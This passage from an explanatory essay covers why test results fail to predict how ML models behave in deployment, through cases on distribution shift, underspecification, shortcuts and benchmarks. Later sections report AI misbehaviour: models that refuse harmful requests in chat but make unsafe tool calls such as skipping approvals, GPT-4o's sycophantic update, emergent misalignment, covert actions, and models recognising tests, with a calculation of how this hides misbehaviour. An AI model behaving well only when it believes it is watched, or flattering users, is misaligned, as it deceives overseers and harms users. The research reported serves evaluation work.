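*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such estimators and found that they did badly when the deployment data contained subgroups defined by an attribute that had been strongly but accidentally correlated with the label, as when a model has learned a shortcut. When the researchers instead formed subgroups from single categories of image, which removed the strong accidental correlation, the five methods they tried ranked accuracies fairly well, with an average rank correlation between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the category. The failure is a problem for users because they most want to predict deployment accuracy when a model relies on an accidental correlation.

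### Algorithms that may decline to answer

Another response is to allow the algorithm to return no classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data, then either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with high probability. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the deployment distribution must be at most ε (soundness). If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it must accept (completeness). Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by always rejecting.

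The simplest example is a halfspace, a classifier that separates inputs with one flat boundary. When the boundary passes through the centre of the data, a large training set determines its position almost exactly, leaving only a thin zone where the correct label is uncertain. The algorithm counts how many deployment inputs fall in that zone. It accepts if there are few, since the labels everywhere else are certain, and rejects if there are many.

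For richer classes, such as decision trees, the algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k input features. It rejects if any moment differs noticeably between the training and deployment inputs. If they match, it fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when enough moments match, its average is nearly the same on both sets of inputs, and a polynomial that fits the training data well also fits the deployment data well.

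This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because the algorithm still needs an assumption about the labels, though not about the deployment inputs. A single function in the class must label both datasets correctly. Given the dusk photographs, the algorithm would have to reject if the class contained functions that fit the company's data but gave those photographs different labels from one another. When no function fits both datasets, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ plus ε, and the paper proves that no such algorithm can avoid depending on λ. How far one can trust an acceptance therefore depends on how confident one is that λ is small.

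The efficient versions also assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that some such assumption is necessary even for halfspaces, unless there is an efficient solution to a learning problem for which none has been found in decades. They proved this by showing that rejecting a whole dataset is computationally as hard as rejecting individual inputs, which seems the more delicate task. If the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the deployment data, halfspaces can be learned efficiently without such an assumption.

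*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended the method to broad classes of regression problems, still without assumptions about the deployment inputs. The original definition also lets an algorithm reject over a trivial difference between the two input distributions. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a "tolerant" learner, which must also accept when the distributions are close but not identical. It builds a filter to remove unusual inputs and bases its decision on how many deployment inputs are removed. All these algorithms train their own classifier, so none of them would have certified the finished model that the cooperative had bought.

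### Testing the model somewhere else

The direct remedy is to collect labels in the new setting. In medicine this is called external validation, which means testing a model on data from a site or period that its developer did not use.

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a recent example from the Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies. The model classifies pregnant women as high or low risk from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. Researchers trained it on Asian benchmark datasets and tested it on 382 clinical records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random high-risk case above a random low-risk one, fell from 0.964 to 0.865. With specificity held at 80%, sensitivity fell from 95.7% to 74.5%. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks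 and observed frequencies, rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points.

A pure label shift could have produced the calibration error, but it couldn't have lowered the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of high-risk cases. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% intervals for the two AUROC figures are far apart. Something else must have differed, perhaps how high-risk women present at these hospitals, or how the people who labelled the records defined high risk. The training data also mattered. In Nigeria, models trained on one public source reached an AUROC of 0.920, and those trained on another reached 0.816. In the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581 and the model flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. That AUROC is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.430 to 0.732, because the group had only about 127 women.

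A drop like this may mean that the model is faulty or that the new patients are harder to predict. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate the two. They used records of 10,693 patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter at one of five Dutch hospitals, 3.3% of whom died within 30 days. They held out each hospital in turn, trained a model on 80% of the other four hospitals' patients to predict death, and tested it on the remaining 20% and on the held-out hospital. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), where lower is better.

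At four of the five hospitals, the model did worse than in the internal test. The researchers reweighted each hospital's patients so that their recorded characteristics matched those of the patients used to develop the model. The gap shrank or vanished at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that differences in patients contributed to it. At Hospital 5, most of the gap remained, possibly because of concept drift, overfitting, or differences that the records don't capture. Some of it could also be noise, since that hospital had roughly 45 deaths.

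They also scored how unusual each patient was, using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it only on patients from the development hospitals, so it rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, and the size of its error was the patient's score. At all five hospitals, the Brier score was markedly worse for patients unlike those in the development data. Prevalence may again explain some of that difference, because even a perfectly calibrated model gets a worse Brier score in a group where deaths are more common, as long as fewer than half the patients die.

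How reassuring the reweighted results are depends on where the model will be used. Hospital 4's poor result is little reason to avoid using the model at the four hospitals that supplied its training data, provided that staff can spot the occasional very unusual patient. At Hospital 4, those patients are part of the ordinary caseload, so the original, unweighted score is the relevant one.

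## Models with equal scores that behave differently in use

A change in the data can make one model fail while another with the same validation score still works. This happened when Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors on slides from a new hospital, probably because the models had learned to use different features of the slides.

### Two features that predict equally well

Suppose a developer wants a model that tells ducks from hens. The bird's shape gives the right answer in 95% of the collected photographs. The background also gives the right answer in 95% of them, because most of the ducks are on water and most of the hens are on grass. The users keep both birds in farmyards, where the background gives the right answer only 60% of the time.

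One model relies on shape and another on background. A third uses both and guesses when they conflict. If the two features mislead independently of each other, the results are:

| Model relies on | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 95% | 95% |
| Background | 95% | 60% |
| Both, guessing when they conflict | 95% | 77.5% |

Combining the features doesn't raise the held-out score, because when they conflict in the collected photographs, each is equally likely to be right. A larger held-out set would only measure the same 95% more precisely.

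D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. Underspecification is harmless if the models behave alike wherever people use them. Other researchers call the set of equally good models the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Underspecification differs from overfitting because the three bird models can all do as well on held-out data as on training data. It also differs from distribution shift, because the shift is the same for all three models, but how much performance drops depends on which one the training procedure happened to return.

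If the background instead gave the right answer in 97% of the collected photographs, the held-out score would favour the background model. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and give the example of a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining helps distinguish a structural failure from underspecification, because a structural failure should recur in every retrained model, whereas underspecification makes the size of the failure vary between models.

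### An epidemic with two explanations

Underspecification doesn't require a large neural network. One of the examples in the same paper is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the number of people whom one infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

so early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 1.3 and D is 1, the rate is 0.3 per day. If β is 0.35 and D is 20, it is also 0.3. But in the first case about 3% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 58%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the starting guess for D determined which forecast came out.

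They also proved a result about a simplified neural network whose first layer has random, fixed weights. Two such networks with different random weights have the same error on the original distribution, but someone who knows the weights of one can construct a small shift in the data that triples its error and barely affects the other's. This is a worst case, since ordinary shifts aren't designed to harm a particular model.

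### Retraining with a new random seed

Training a neural network involves chance elements, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes these, and developers usually pick it arbitrarily. In a study published in 2022, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with new seeds and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, each designed to probe a particular aspect of a model's behaviour.

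Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the usual held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the usual images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

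The spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The copies averaged about 26%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. All 50 did almost equally badly, so choosing a better seed would not have prevented the failure.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, varying only the random values at the start of the last training stage. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. This difference was significant even after allowing for the small sample of 287 images from the new camera type. Two models with similar calibration on the familiar cameras had markedly different calibration on the new one. A parallel experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence, because chance could explain the variation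 between models for three of the four skin types analysed.

The language experiments used BERT, a model that learns from large amounts of text before developers adapt it to a task. The researchers trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. On one task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers then measured the correlation between each model's tendency to link an occupation with "he" or "she" and the share of women in that occupation in the United States. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a second task, judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. More accurate models were not reliably more or less stereotyped, so the training data did not force a model to use the stereotype.

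The last experiment used the health records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Fifteen models, built from three network designs with five seeds each, had similar held-out scores. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. The recorded times and tests partly reflect how a hospital schedules its work, which may differ at another hospital. After these changes, the models' scores fell and differed more from one another. Two models that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in patients' records.

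Retrained models may still be equally good on the original distribution. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points on the test set. But the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points. Under distribution shift, however, the differences between runs were real and large. Developers therefore gain almost nothing by choosing the rerun that scores best on ordinary held-out data, though their choice may matter a great deal if the data shifts.

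### Different answers for the same patient

Equally accurate models can also make different mistakes. Even without distribution shift, two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of cases.

For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 medical image classifiers in groups of 50. The classifiers in each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The proportion of test images for which predictions varied within a group ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood cell classifiers to 50% for one group of breast ultrasound classifiers.

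Accuracy within a group differed by up to 16%, but this spread mainly reflects how little a small test can distinguish. It comes from breast ultrasound, which had only 78 validation images and 156 test images. The researchers counted a model as equal to the best in its group if the confidence intervals for their error rates overlapped. In the group with the 16% spread, the best model's test error was 9.6%, so another model could have an error of up to about 22% and still count as equal. A more sensitive test, which compares two models image by image, distinguished 59% of the models in that group from the best one on the test images. That comparison also favours the best model, because the researchers picked it using the same images.

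### A shortcut in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the intended use, like the background in the bird photographs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to find out what the models had learned.

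As in the earlier work, the positive and negative examples came from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

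DeGrave and colleagues looked for the shortcut using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the small markers that show which side is left or right. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

A highlighted marker might still have had little effect on the diagnosis, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive image and a negative one. The swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and divided them by nearly 300 in the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This experiment is strong evidence that the model used the markers, although it covers only one pair of images.

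The team also ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models failed in the same way, and so did models scored only on whether a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of variants to allow for randomness in training, so one unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the failure. The failure looks largely structural, because a model that perfectly recognised each image's source would have classified every held-out image correctly. Probably few patients were affected. Imaging Technology News quoted DeGrave as saying that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent".

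### An agent that ignores the coin

Shortcuts also affect agents, which are systems that take a series of actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels.

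When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. Training had rewarded "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, and the agent had learned the second. A held-out test on new levels of the original kind could not have revealed this, because reaching the end of those levels always meant reaching the coin.

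Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Either colour or shape would have identified the target in training, so something else in the training procedure must have led the agent to favour colour.

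The CoinRun agents behaved this way consistently across several seeds, whereas changing the seed changed the result with the pixelated photographs. Training may produce the same shortcut every time even though the data permit a better solution, so agreement among retrained models doesn't prove that they have learned the intended task.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Developers of language models train them to refuse harmful requests and often test the refusals in ordinary chat. Many of these models now work as agents that can call tools, such as a program that makes a bank transfer. A model that refuses a request in words may still carry it out when it has a tool.

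In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They posed each request once in plain chat and once with tools available. They then used fixed rules to check the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required approval or entering "skip_approval" in its place.

Llama-3.1-70B refused 76% of the harmful requests in chat, and Qwen3-14B refused 75%. With tools available, Llama made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused, and Qwen on 52%. The models come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate underspecification in one training procedure, but a buyer choosing by chat score would still miss the difference in tool use.

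Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but only because it rarely called a tool. It did so on 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A safety reminder in the instructions helped some models much more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, it cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

The tool prompts told the models to use particular tools, so the wording changed along with the tools, and either change could have caused some of the unsafe calls. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used identical prompts with and without tools, and also found that models that followed safety rules in text broke them when they had tools.

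The form of a question can affect a model's behaviour even without tools. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that develop broad misbehaviour, such as giving dangerous advice, after training on examples of insecure code. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code.

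They then asked the same questions but told the model to write each answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the coding examples. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code, 22.3% of the answers were now misaligned. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. After this later training, the models could pass the standard test but still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small and artificial, so their percentages are not estimates of how often commercial models misbehave.

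### What the remedies need to know in advance

A stress test can expose a shortcut, but only if someone suspects the shortcut first. The developer of the bird classifier could paste ducks onto grass and hens onto water, and the background model would get almost every picture wrong. One stress test is also a poor substitute for another. Among the 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. Changing the seed can change the result, so a developer has to repeat the tests after retraining.

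Testing a model at another hospital takes less imagination, but it can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both of their collections, so a model could exploit positioning and still do well on the outside data. They concluded that less than half of their models' performance came from real signs of disease.

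Automated searches are similarly limited, because they can rule out only the shortcuts that their designers chose to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models trained to detect particular shortcuts, including differences in sharpness and contrast. The models detected both in COVIDx, a public X-ray collection, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

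Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models given the same task, can be a sign of failure that requires no labels and doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. The shape and background models would disagree on 9.5% of the held-out bird photographs and 41% of the users' photographs. But this works only if the ensemble contains both kinds of model. Retrained CoinRun agents would probably all run past the coin, so there would be no disagreement to detect. Taking a majority vote can also fail, since an ensemble of two background models and one shape model would be only as accurate as the background models, 60% in use.

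Lockfisch and colleagues tried ensembles that answered only when every member agreed and left the other cases to a doctor. The ensembles' answers were more accurate, and in most of the experiments different ensembles also agreed with each other more often. On the chest X-rays, however, all the members made some of the same mistakes, so the ensembles gave those wrong answers instead of leaving the cases to a doctor.

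Developers can also constrain what a model learns. When the problem is underspecification, this doesn't have to lower the held-out score, because a model without the shortcut can score just as well. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney data and got the same held-out performance. They had to know that the model should not use the time of day. A general instruction to ignore the source of the COVID-19 images would not have worked, because source and diagnosis coincided exactly in the training data.

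More varied training data can break the link between a shortcut and the label. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues needed much more variation in a maze game, where an agent trained to find cheese in the corner kept using the location as a guide until they had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In both games, the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

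*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin even though the coin was always at the end of the level during rewarded training. The agent continued to learn in altered levels without rewards. The developer therefore doesn't need to label the new situations, but must have access to them before relying on the agent.

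## Tests that examine something other than what is deployed

If the wheat company's labels recorded only whether an expert saw rust, a model could agree with the expert about every leaf, both at the research station and in the growers' fields, and still give bad advice on whether to spray. A little rust just before harvest, for example, may not be worth treating. Newer test data would not fix this, nor would a model that used no shortcuts.

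The third premise is that the test has the same target, system and conditions as deployment. When this is false, the model may have failed to generalise, or the test may have measured the wrong thing. A developer can find out which by repeating the test, with the original scoring, on fresh inputs from deployment. If the score falls, the model has failed to generalise, and better training data may help. If the score does not fall but users are still unhappy, the test measured the wrong thing, and training for a higher score may not make the model more useful.

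### Code that passes its tests but is not good enough to use

Most programming benchmarks run automated tests on the code a model writes. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether other people can read the code and build on it. The research organisation METR (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

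The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Acceptance was on average 35 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

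Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't properly fix the bug, so passing the automated tests didn't guarantee correctness either. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review, and METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. But the maintainers overlooked missing tests, which favoured the models. An earlier METR study, from 2025, tested one model on 18 much larger tasks, and its reviewers found none of the model's changes ready to merge.

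Automated tests can also reject correct code, as some in SWE-bench Verified did. OpenAI says this happened because developers wrote those tests to check one specific change.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that the coding company Cognition designed to measure whether maintainers would merge a model's code change. Maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects and marked some criteria as blockers, which a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change is scored by the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets. Automated tests check whether the code works, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. The benchmark also takes the tests written by the model being evaluated and runs them on the original, unrepaired code. They should fail there, because a test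 that passes hasn't detected the problem.

One task required a function to handle every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program printed the right text, so a test of its output would have passed. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

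In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria test thoroughness, such as whether the model repairs the same bug in a neighbouring piece of code that the request didn't mention. Cognition argues that most coding benchmarks spell out every requirement, whereas users increasingly give a short request and expect the model to work out the rest. These are some of the launch scores:

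| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |

SWE-2 ranked third among the eight models on the older version and sixth on the newer one. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so it is unclear from the table how much of the drop comes from stricter standards.

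The best score so far is 49.1%, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives for Fable 5.2. This is a weighted score, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Since no change can score more than 100%, the share that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher.

It is harder to judge how well clearing FrontierCode's blockers predicts a real merge. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro, but that figure comes from Cognition's own analysis. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also prevents outsiders from inspecting the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page carries the label "Not enough info".

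Epoch AI also tried models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published the following month, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the percentages may not apply to other workplaces.

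The gap METR found is mostly a measurement failure. The models would probably pass the automated tests about as often on other bugs of the same kind. A better remedy is to have the people who will use the work judge a sample of it, and then to check how well the automated score predicts their judgement.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

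OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Results from offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

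The trial involved real users and the real product, so distribution shift is an unlikely explanation. It measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can make people like an answer without making it better. Training had also rewarded user approval, so a trial that measured approval was unlikely to detect the harm from optimizing for it too much. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy separately and be willing to delay the release because of it, and it later promised to do both.

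### The model and the product built on it

People usually meet a language model as part of a larger product. The product's developer adds instructions, tools, stored memories, retrieved documents and an interface, which together make up the scaffolding. According to Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, testing the model cannot by itself establish how the product behaves. They write

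B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour in deployment, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding, and C is the context, including who the users are and who oversees the system.

One example is a pair of medical products that share the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, one product passes the question to the model and returns its first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Someone who knows only the model can't predict which behaviour a doctor will see, so in statistical terms the model does not identify the behaviour.

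The argument assumes that S and C affect the behaviour in question and that the test did not fix them at their deployment values. Every test runs the weights with some prompt and some settings, so it measures f(M, S₀, C₀), where S₀ and C₀ are the scaffolding and context that the tester happened to use. Whether these match deployment depends on who is testing. A company that tests its finished product on its intended users can make them match, and if it does, the argument does not apply to its score. The argument applies much more strongly to a buyer who reads a public score and builds something different on the same model.

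S matters more for some models than for others, so its effect has to be measured. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three models with four sets of instructions, from plain chat to an explicit request to help the user check the answer. Coders scored 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for how well the model supported such checking, without knowing which instructions it had been given. The explicit request raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under every set of instructions. A comparison using Claude's lower average would have made the two models look almost the same. Because the instructions affected the models differently, no fixed correction can convert a score under one set of instructions into a score under another.

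GPT-4o's result also limits the argument, because a test of that property under any one of the four sets of instructions would have predicted the results under the other three. The experiment is small, with 15 transcripts for each combination, and it isn't surprising that a model helps users check its answers when told to.

A buyer can also know a good deal about B without identifying it exactly. If a buyer knew that changes of scaffolding never moved a model's accuracy by more than 3 points, they could still count on at least 87% from a model with a published score of 90%. But the effect can be much larger. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) collects studies of AI agents for industrial maintenance. In one, Llama 4 Maverick reached 50–68% accuracy when it looked up reference material in a single pass and about 90% when it could search in several steps.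 The multi-step set-up took about two minutes per task, compared with at most 20 seconds for the simpler one, so a company might well deploy the less accurate one. That study used only ten scenarios. In another, with 40, switching on extended reasoning raised a model's score for clarity from 61% to 92% but made no difference to whether it retrieved the right data.

A score can also depend on what the tester counts as part of the system. Claude Fable 5 declines some test questions, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer them instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted Opus 4.8's answers, but much lower when they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The combined score would mislead customers unless their product has the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on.

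When the scaffolding changes the instructions, it also changes the model's input, so a resulting drop in performance is partly a failure of generalisation. Gupta and colleagues found a similar failure in models that made unsafe tool calls in response to requests they had refused in chat. Training on more varied instructions may help, but a developer who tests the finished product will find the problem without having to classify it.

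### The same weights on different hardware

Even identical inputs can produce different outputs, because computers round the result of each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A model spread over several processors adds its numbers in a different order from the same model on a single processor. The discrepancies are tiny and change an answer only when two options are nearly tied. But a language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and one changed piece can alter everything after it.

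Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, moved HuatuoGPT2-7B, a medical language model, from a standard set-up to one with two processors and different serving software, keeping the weights, questions and settings the same. The model's output changed on 24.9% of 14,369 questions from an American collection, 25.8% of 34,253 from a Chinese one, and 45.8% of 16,407 from a third.

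These rates measure how often the responses differ, not how often they are wrong, and some responses may differ only in wording. If the move corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, the model's validation accuracy stays the same even though a quarter of the questions get a different response. But a doctor who had checked how the model handled particular cases could no longer rely on those checks.

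Wang and colleagues also report rates from 21% to 98% for models that interpret medical images. These are the success rates of a deliberate search for tiny changes to an image that left the single-processor answer correct but made the multi-processor answer wrong. A hospital would see such images far less often. Running the most sensitive parts of each model at higher numerical precision cut the search's average success rate from 56% to 21%.

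Faults in serving software can be worse than rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler fault and could remove the most probable next word from consideration.

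Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The model's weights were sound, so retraining would not have helped. Anthropic's remedies included developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

### Models that can tell when they are being tested

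Even a test that uses the right target and the finished product can differ from real use in ways the model can detect. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results measure how well models can recognize a test, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

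System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, provide some evidence about whether models recognise tests without being prompted to. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the outside testing organisation Apollo Research saw so many such remarks in preliminary trials that it gave no formal assessment. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Counts of remarks are an imperfect guide, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, or mention the possibility and then ignore it.

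Recognising a test affects a model's score only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some unknown part of the improvement may therefore not occur in real use. Similarly, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour rose moderately in some cases.

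A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it misbehaves in a share r of all its tests, its rate in the tests it does not recognise is

r / (1 − a)

Suppose also that unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real use. A model that misbehaves in 1% of its tests would then misbehave in about 1.1% of real use if it recognises 13% of its tests, 5% if it recognises 80%, and 100% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, it could pass them all and still misbehave at any rate in use. As with the leaf model's dusk photographs, the available data would then contain nothing about the cases that matter.

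This is a worst-case calculation, because many models may behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. Recognising a test could even make the results too pessimistic, if a model does something harmful because it treats the scenario as fictional.

If a model does behave worse in real use than in tests, it has failed to generalise, and the tests have failed to measure how it behaves once deployed. Its good behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, which have become a kind of shortcut. Developers could improve measurement by building tests from records of real use and monitoring the model after release. To improve generalisation, they would need to train the model to behave the same way in both settings. Training it only to stop mentioning tests could leave its behaviour unchanged while removing the evidence that developers use to estimate a.

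## How many test examples a guarantee needs

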